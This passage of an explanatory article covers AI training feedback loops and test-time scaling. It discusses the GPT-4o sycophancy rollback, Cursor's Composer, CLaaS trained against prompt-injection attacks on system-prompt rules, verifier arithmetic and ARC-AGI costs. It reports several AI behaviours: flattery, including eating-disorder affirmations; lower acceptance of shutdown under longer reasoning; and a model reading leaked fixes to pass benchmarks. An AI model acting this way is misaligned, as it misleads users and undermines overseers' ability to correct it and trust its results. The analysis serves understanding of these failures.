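candid: 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the candid reply as long as w is below 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes to the training each raise it by 0.1. Either change alone brings w to 0.3 and the model stays candid, but both together bring it to 0.4 and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial alone but the combination may have tipped the model toward flattery. OpenAI published no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings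 contributed.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The new version generally did well in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy.

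No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against good test results, and it chose to release the update.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. If people like flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test.

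After release, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

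In its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. In the second postmortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates.

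Neither postmortem reports measurements of sycophancy before or after the rollback, so they don't show how much the restored version still flattered people. Public concern continued after the rollback, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a later New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers.

### How the two cases differ

| | Composer | GPT-4o |
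|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | About five hours | Usually months |
| Users' signal | Responses to the agent's work, including its edits | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Who noticed the fault | Cursor, through monitoring (needless questions) | Users and OpenAI, after release |
| Remedy | A changed reward and further training | A new system prompt, then the previous version |

A short cycle lets a company correct a fault quickly, but it also gives the fault more chances to grow. Composer's loop could go through about 19 updates in the four days between the start of OpenAI's release and the start of its rollback. If each update made the model slightly more likely to ask needless questions, none would look alarming on its own, and going back one version would fix very little. Cursor had to change the reward, because the old one would have pushed the model in the same direction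 again. GPT-4o's fault appeared in one large step, so it was obvious which version to restore.

A programmer can run Composer's code and will probably change or delete it if it doesn't work. Someone who asks GPT-4o whether to leave a job or confront a relative may not find out for months whether the advice was good, but can give it a thumbs-up immediately. Edits are a better signal in this respect, though they still depend on how carefully people check the code. A coding agent that praised a programmer's bad design and then built it competently might score well on every measure that Cursor published.

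### CLaaS and tasks that happen only once

Outside companies can't examine Cursor's data or reward, but a small research system works on a similar principle. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), a server that answers an agent's requests and trains the model in the background. A developer connects an existing agent by changing one line of code.

The model gets only one attempt at each scenario, as it would with a real customer. GRPO doesn't work here because it compares several attempts at the same task. To learn more from each attempt, CLaaS stores it in a replay buffer, from which training draws random batches. It trains a LoRA adapter on these batches and loads the new version while the model keeps answering requests.

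Reusing old attempts makes the data less on-policy, which Cursor tries to avoid. CLaaS partly corrects for this with a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that produced the output

If the older model gave an output a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the ratio of new to old is 1.5. In two of the three training methods tested, a well-rewarded output stops contributing to increases in its own probability once this ratio passes 1.2, which limits how much an old success can change the model.

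The researchers tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios from the IH-Challenge benchmark. In each, the model must follow several rules in its system prompt while another model, playing the user, tries to make it break them. The attacker gets up to three tries and learns after each whether it succeeded. Without further training, Qwen3-8B withstood 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one try and 27.2% when it had three. Some of the drop may be because the attacker adapted, but extra tries would lower the figure even if it didn't.

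The scenarios came in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers saved a checkpoint and tested it on all five.

| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| In-context learning | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

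Forgetting is the average drop from a group's best score after the model has trained on it to its final score. REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that need only one attempt per task. SDPO here is the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues. All three weight-changing methods finished well ahead of in-context learning, which put feedback from earlier attacks into the prompt and dropped the oldest entries to stay within 20,000 tokens.

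With REINFORCE++, replaying old attempts raised final success from 31.2% when each attempt stayed in the store for one update to 43.9% when it stayed for 25, but training collapsed at 50. With SDPO, success rose from 45.3% at one update to 75.2% at 50. How much old data a system can reuse therefore depends on the training method.

CLaaS had an easier signal to learn from than Composer or GPT-4o. A program checked every response against the rules, whereas a person's reaction gives only a hint of whether the work was good. SDPO's teacher also received feedback that a failed response had given in to an attack and that the system prompt took priority. All 100 scenarios were attacks, and the forgetting score covered only earlier attacks, so the results can't show whether the model became too likely to treat ordinary requests as attacks. That fault would resemble Composer's tendency to avoid making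 edits. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype and haven't reported a trial with live users.

### One update for everyone

Cursor and OpenAI each pooled reactions from its users and trained one model for all of them, so neither system learns about a particular user this way. If a programmer tells Composer that a project never uses a certain library, that reaction becomes a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens. The next version probably won't avoid the library in that project, but it may behave differently for the programmer because of what thousands of other users liked.

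ChatGPT's memory feature adapts to individual users through saved notes, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI found that the feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A model that learned separately for each user would need separate weights for each. A full copy of Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, so keeping one for each of millions of users would be impractical. An adapter like the one in CLaaS is far smaller, and a company could in principle keep one for each customer on top of a shared model. Fallah and colleagues tested one adapter on one stream of scenarios, so they have not shown how keeping one for each customer would work in practice.

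Data is another obstacle, because no single programmer produces the billions of tokens that Cursor collects for each update. Cursor is exploring tailoring Composer to an organisation or a type of work instead. That would give each version more reactions to learn from. Colleagues would also share a version, which might make faults easier to notice than if everyone had their own. Hundreds of millions of people could compare notes on GPT-4o's flattery, yet OpenAI did not conclude that something was wrong until the third day after the release began.

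## Three ways to spend more computation on one problem

Cursor and OpenAI retrained their models, hoping to improve every later answer. A model can also do better on a single problem by computing for longer, without changing its weights. Suppose a competition mathematics problem needs ten steps and a model gets each step right 79.4% of the time. One wrong step makes the answer wrong, so the model solves the problem in 0.794¹⁰ ≈ 10% of its attempts.

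*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's possible replies to a question as a tree that branches at each token, with each finished answer at the tip of a branch. The paper distinguishes three ways of spending extra computation on this tree.

| Method | What the extra computation does | Their term |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | Produces several finished answers, then picks one | Leaf-level scaling |
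| A longer chain of thought | Extends or revises a single line of reasoning | Single-trajectory sequential scaling |
| Search | Scores unfinished solutions and continues the best | Prefix-level scaling |

Many systems combine these methods, most often by searching first and then choosing among the finished answers.

### Many separate attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

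chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the ten-step problem, the probability p that a single attempt is right is 0.1. Ten attempts contain at least one right answer 65% of the time, and fifty attempts 99.5% of the time.

The formula applies to a single problem, so a benchmark average can't replace p. If a model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 10% whether it gets one attempt or fifty. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where the model has the same chance on every problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt, and 7.1% in at least one of 10,000 attempts. If the model had had a 0.02% chance on every problem, it would have solved 86% of them in 10,000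 attempts, so its chance on most of them must have been far below 0.02%.

Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one right answer "coverage". Coverage often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each equal gain took several times as many attempts as the one before. *Large Language Monkeys* also reports results on real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. However, the benchmark's own tests identified the successful fixes, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests.

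Newer models show the same pattern. Hariri and colleagues had each of 20 model configurations answer 120 competition mathematics questions 80 times. The median configuration answered 56.5% of the questions correctly in one attempt, 82.1% in at least one of 80 attempts, and only 15.0% in all 80.

### Choosing by majority vote

Fifty attempts are of little use without a way to tell which one is right. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the model's wrong answers to the ten-step problem were all different, the right answer would appear about ten times in 100 attempts and would almost always win.

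But the model often repeats the same mistake and reaches the same wrong answer. Suppose it gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the right answer 10% of the time, and a different wrong answer in each remaining attempt. In 100 attempts, the common wrong answer gets about 30 votes and the right answer about 10. Voting over 100 attempts then picks the right answer less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

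Voting stops improving while coverage keeps rising because the additional right answers are rare, and voting selects the most common answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights raised its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried voting, a separate scoring model and a mixture of the two, and the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

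Of the models that Hariri and colleagues tested on the 120 questions, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights had the highest single-attempt accuracy, 75.6%. At least one of its 80 attempts was right on 91.7% of the questions, but voting reached only 78.3%. Picking the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability lowered accuracy to 65.8% at 80 attempts, so the model's confidence in its wording was a poor guide to whether it was right.

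### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier judges each candidate answer separately, so a right answer can win even if it appears only once. The difficulty is that most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose one accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. Drawing more answers can't improve this share, because it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. It only makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer. If the model stops at the first accepted answer, it ends with a right one 55% of the time with up to ten attempts and 69% of the time with up to fifty. With a perfect verifier, these figures would be 65% and 99.5%.

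The same verifier does much worse on a harder problem. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 17% of the accepted answers are right. Accepted answers are least reliable on hard problems, which also need the most attempts.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often programs that passed a coding benchmark's ordinary tests failed a more thorough set. Weaker models produced more of these programs. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

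Stroebl and colleagues also considered the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, an accepted answer to the ten-step problem scores 0.69 − 0.31c on average. Once c exceeds 2.2, it is better not to attempt the problem. They found that even when the computation used was not counted against the score, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard. The models in these experiments are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model with an imperfect verifier.

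Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. Software tests make both kinds of mistake. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code, and that the tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

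Even an incomplete test can be a better guide than a model's own judgment. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 problems, for 500 sets of three. At least one program was right in 457 sets. When each model judged its own three programs, it submitted a right one in 376 sets. Running the programs on the few examples in the problem statement and submitting the one that passed the most produced a right one in 453 sets.

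Much of the judges' deficit came from cases where they returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised their total to 437. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, judging with the same fallback gave 186 right answers out of 292 and voting gave 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

### One longer chain of thought

A longer chain of thought can raise p above 10%, whereas separate attempts leave p unchanged and only give the model more chances to succeed. Suppose the model checks each of its ten steps, notices half of the wrong ones and redoes each of those once. Its success rate per step rises from 79.4% to 87.6%, and its chance of solving the problem rises from 10% to 27%. This needs no verifier outside the model, but if the model misses an early mistake, it has no alternative line of reasoning to fall back on.

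OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made models trained to reason at length widely known. *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes a plot from the announcement in which accuracy rose with both more training and more computation per answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open model that also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

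This training scores the final answer and, as with GRPO, makes every token of a successful chain more probable. If chains that include a recheck succeed 27% of the time and the others 10%, rechecks will be overrepresented in the successful chains, and the model will write them more often without anyone having to label them as good reasoning. Over many updates the chains tend to get longer, because on hard problems the habits that lead to right answers take more tokens.

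Developers can also force a model to keep working by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and appending a word such as "Wait". *s1* (2025) tested this technique and others, measuring how accuracy changes as a model writes more before answering. On a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy reached 57% at about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. The methods tested eventually stopped improving accuracy, or failed because the model ran out of context window or developers could no longer control how much it wrote.

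Users now control how long a model reasons mostly through effort settings like Claude's. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI and Google offer similar levels, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a numeric setting. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Companies build these settings in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, report that OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a cost per token that depends on the effort value. A simple reward of this type would be

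reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × (thousands of tokens)

Suppose another 10,000 tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 10% to 30%, adding 0.2 to the expected reward. If λ is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the penalty for those tokens is 0.1, so training favours continuing. If λ is 0.03, the penalty is 0.3, so training favours stopping. A model trained with many values of λ, each paired with an effort level, learns to produce chains of different lengths at different levels. This reward does not ensure that a higher level will solve every problem that a lower one solves.

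Hariri and colleagues show what effort adds when a model also makes many attempts. They drew 80 answers to each of 186 recent competition problems. They used another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as the verifier, and it scored each answer without seeing the correct one.

| Model and effort | At least one right in 80 | Answer chosen by the verifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
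| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |

When gpt-oss-20b went from medium to high effort, it found right answers to only three more problems, but the verifier chose correctly on eleven more. Longer reasoning may have helped here mainly by making right answers more common or their reasoning easier to judge. At high effort, 16% of answers reached the 81,920-token cap, compared with none at low effort.

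A long chain also takes time because the model has to write it in order, but separate attempts can run side by side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one longer chain used fewer tokens than voting over several attempts, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

### Search over partial solutions

Search is meant to catch a mistake before the model builds on it. Suppose the model writes four versions of each step, and a scorer chooses the one to continue from. A ten-step solution then takes about as much writing as four complete attempts. With a perfect scorer, a step would fail only if all four versions were wrong, which happens 0.2% of the time. The model would then solve the problem 98% of the time, while four separate attempts would include a right answer only 34% of the time.

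The advantage depends almost entirely on the scorer. If the scorer picks a right step 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which is hardly better than the four separate attempts with a perfect verifier. If it picks a right step 95% of the time, the chance is 60%. Choosing steps at random brings the chance back to 10%.

Hariri and colleagues describe several kinds of scorer. The simplest, used in ordinary beam search, ranks partial solutions by the probability the model assigns them, which doesn't directly measure whether they will lead to a correct answer. A process reward model learns from individual steps that people or programs have graded. A value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

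A system can also estimate that chance by finishing each partial solution several times and checking the results. After three correct steps of the ten-step problem, seven remain, and the model completes them correctly 20% of the time. Ten trial completions will therefore all fail 11% of the time, and the search may then drop a correct start.

The main danger of search is dropping a branch that leads to the right answer. Once the system has discarded every such branch, more computation on the remaining ones can't recover the answer. Separate attempts don't have this problem, because each one runs to the end. Discarding a partial solution is safe only if a check proves that no continuation can succeed, as when a half-finished sudoku already has the same digit twice in one row. Learned scorers don't prove this, and they may score an unusual but correct approach poorly for several steps while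 favoring a wrong one that reads smoothly.

Search also leaves hardware idle. Candidates for the same step differ in length, and the system must wait for the slowest one to finish before comparing them. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) found that this waiting took up about 20% to 55% of the running time for a small Qwen model that kept four or eight candidates at a time, with higher shares on harder problems.

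### Matching the method to the problem

Spending the same amount of computation on every problem wastes most of it. To have a 90% chance of at least one right answer, a model needs 4 attempts on a problem it solves half the time, 22 on one it solves 10% of the time, and 2,302 on one it solves 0.1% of the time. If it makes 22 attempts at each, 18 of those on the easiest problem are unnecessary, and all 22 on the hardest give only a 2% chance of success.

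Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the best method varied with the difficulty of the question. Choosing the method by difficulty was more than four times as efficient as drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With the same total computation, a small model could also beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best search method also depended on the model and the step scorer. With a well-matched method, a model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on MATH.

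Such wins are harder to find in the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, which set five inexpensive models with extra computation against Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. Opus solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems, and the best of the other models solved 52. On tasks that involved using apps, Opus completed 148 of 160, and the best of the others completed 82. In programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 problems in one attempt, so more computation could have helped it solve at most one more.

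Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance. When Sun and colleagues asked current models to choose their own effort level from a task's description, the choices were not consistently better than random. They got better results by starting each model at its lowest effort with reasoning switched on, and retrying at its highest only if a correctness check failed. Across eight models and four benchmarks, this rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, it raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from 83.0% to 88.6% and reduced the cost by 17%.

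Part of that gain comes from an uneven comparison, because the rule allows a second attempt and the fixed setting does not. The rule also depends on a reliable check, which often doesn't exist outside benchmarks.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A model that reconsiders an answer may repair a wrong one or spoil a right one. If it repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, then, as Yang and colleagues write it,

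change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

Reconsidering an answer can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. With r = 10% and d = 5%, it raises accuracy by 8.5 points on problems the model solves 10% of the time and lowers it by 3.5 points on problems the model solves 90% of the time.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) traced this change in R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, on graduate-level science questions.

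| Token budget | Accuracy | Right answers spoiled per wrong answer repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 1.18 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 2.84 |

The final drop of 2.5 points is small, only about five of the test's 198 questions. The steady rise in the last column is better evidence that extra reasoning had stopped helping. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases in which a model reaches the right answer, abandons it while checking, and continues with longer, incorrect reasoning.

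Another way to measure the loss is to interrupt the reasoning at regular points and ask for an answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did this with six open models. On average, their accuracy at the end of reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower than at the best stopping point. This gap probably overstates what a user could gain, because nobody knows the best stopping point beforehand, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

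Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to bring out such failures. For each task, they asked the model for reasoning of different lengths in one set of runs. In another set, they let the model choose the length, drew five answers per question and sorted them from shortest to longest.

| Task | What misled the models | Effect of longer reasoning |
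|---|---|---|
| Count two items described among mathematical puzzles | Irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Count two items described among Python code | Irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; OpenAI's o3 improved on larger requested budgets |
| Predict students' grades | Plausible but weak clues, such as sleep | Opus 4 gave too little weight to hours of study; worked examples largely corrected this |
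| Solve logic puzzles with linked clues | Needless doubts and guesses | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all got worse when they chose their own length; results were mixed otherwise |

In a typical counting question, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Models almost always got this right with little or no reasoning, but when they reasoned longer, they tried to use every number in the prompt. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length, so the effect depended on the kind of question.

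The sorted results may not show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already struggling. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only in those results. Opus 4 got worse at counting in both versions of the experiment, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline. Longer reasoning also changed some answers about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with more, while o3's acceptance rate rose slightly with more reasoning.

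### Do 2026 models still do this?

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the sorting experiment on other benchmarks. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. This suggests that distraction remains a problem, though the method again can't show whether the extra length causes the errors or is a symptom of what causes them.

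Sun and colleagues changed the effort setting directly, which avoids that difficulty. At the highest effort, all eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks that they had solved at the lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. But they ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The results show that higher effort doesn't guarantee success, but they don't establish that it made any of the models worse.

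On some tasks, more reasoning makes little difference. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives models 85 visual tasks, such as counting objects or tracing a path through a picture. Going from no reasoning to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's cost per question nearly a hundredfold and its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. The models missed necessary details in the image, and more reasoning about the wrong details didn't supply them.

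2026 models can still become less accurate when they reason longer, but the best evidence for a large effect comes from tests of 2025 models on questions written to mislead them. The 2026 experiments used other tasks, so they don't show whether the newest models would still get those questions wrong.

### Why checkable answers gain most

All three methods work best when there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Separate attempts require a way to choose the best one, and search requires a way to score partial solutions. A model can reason at length without a verifier when it answers a user, but the training that produced this ability relied on millions of answers that a program could check. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that the attempts must differ in useful ways. Otherwise, more computation may only repeat the same mistake.

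Formal mathematics is close to the ideal case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f in the verifier formula is essentially zero. Every accepted answer to the ten-step problem would be right, and fifty attempts would produce one 99.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean to get this benefit, although the translation also has to be right. No such checker exists for essays or business advice, and a model judging its own work may miss mistakes for the same reasons it made them.

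An agent can't take back an action such as sending an email if the attempt turns out badly, so Yang and colleagues let agents draft several plans and carry out only one, or review their progress every two steps. Neither method raised average success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 app tasks with the reviews and 78 without them. Some of the other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well planning would work with usable plans.

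Tests that correctly accept working code can also pass a model that used its extra computation to find an existing answer instead of solving the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the project's stored history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

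## What OpenAI's o3 spent on ARC-AGI, and what inference costs now

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, using two levels of computation. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with blue, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. People find this easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried a private set of the puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024.

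ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results.

| | Less computation | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much computation. Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both columns, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The second setting solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle, compared with the about $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

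The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the tokens by the price of a comparable model. It changed its choice of model twice, which changed the estimated cost but not the computation. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a launch-day estimate of $6,677 for running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize then used the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive model, and its page still lists $66,772 for the same puzzles. The table above uses a later price of $80 per million tokens.

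OpenAI never released the version of o3 that ARC Prize first tested. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, and later confirmed the released o3 was a different model with less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles.

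### ARC-AGI in late 2026

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses harder rules, often several at once. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

Good scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon became much cheaper. In April 2025, the released version of o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 per task. By November, the best entry in ARC Prize's annual competition had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, about eight times the score for a twelfth of the cost. The comparison somewhat favors the competition entry, because it was built for these puzzles and o3 is a general model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%.

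For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation has published the cost of whole test runs. The figures below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra in September 2026. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compacts it when it gets long.

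| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Higher reasoning effort made the run cheaper here because the model needed fewer moves to finish a game, and each move required another call to the model. Medium effort cost 84% more than maximum effort with the standard harness, and the result was worse.

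The harness affected Astra's score even more than the effort level did. But even with the standard harness, Astra scored about twice the 30.16% that ARC Prize lists for Claude Opus 5 in July, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far. The harness still makes a difference for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, according to Faisal, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

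The best current figure for cost per task comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader collection of tests. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $4 per task on that index. This is an average over very different tasks, so it can't be compared directly with o3's $27 or $4,560 for a grid puzzle.

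### Paying once or paying at every use

Suppose a company can make its model better at legal questions in two ways. It can train the model further for $50 million, or it can let the model reason longer, at an extra 5 cents per query. Assume that both bring the same improvement. The break-even point is

$50,000,000 / $0.05 = 1,000,000,000 queries

| Queries | Cost of training | Cost of longer reasoning |
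|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $50 million (50 cents per query) | $5 million |
| 1 billion | $50 million (5 cents per query) | $50 million |
| 10 billion | $50 million (0.5 cents per query) | $500 million |

Longer reasoning costs 5 cents per query no matter how many people use the model, while the cost of training per query falls as usage grows. Training becomes the cheaper option above a billion queries.

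If only one query in ten needs the longer reasoning and the company can tell which, the average extra cost falls to half a cent per query and the break-even point rises to 10 billion queries. If the company replaces the model after only 400 million queries, the training has cost 12.5 cents per query, and longer reasoning would have been cheaper.

### Ord's argument that inference gains stay expensive

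In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that AI companies are increasingly stuck with the second kind of cost. He writes that the reinforcement learning that produced the first generation of reasoning models added perhaps 1% to the cost of training. It improved the models a little at any given answer length, but its larger effect was to let them make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A company that wants the headline performance therefore pays about 30 times as much for each answer, a cost that Ord says "can't be made up in volume". The leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

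The natural response would be to do more reinforcement learning and less reasoning per answer. Ord argues that this scales badly, and the main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against computation on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale a straight line means

points gained = s × log₁₀(multiple of computation)

where s is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. In the inference graph, 100 times more computation raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, so s is 30. In the training graph, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, so s is roughly half as large. With s at 15, gaining 60 points takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for inference.

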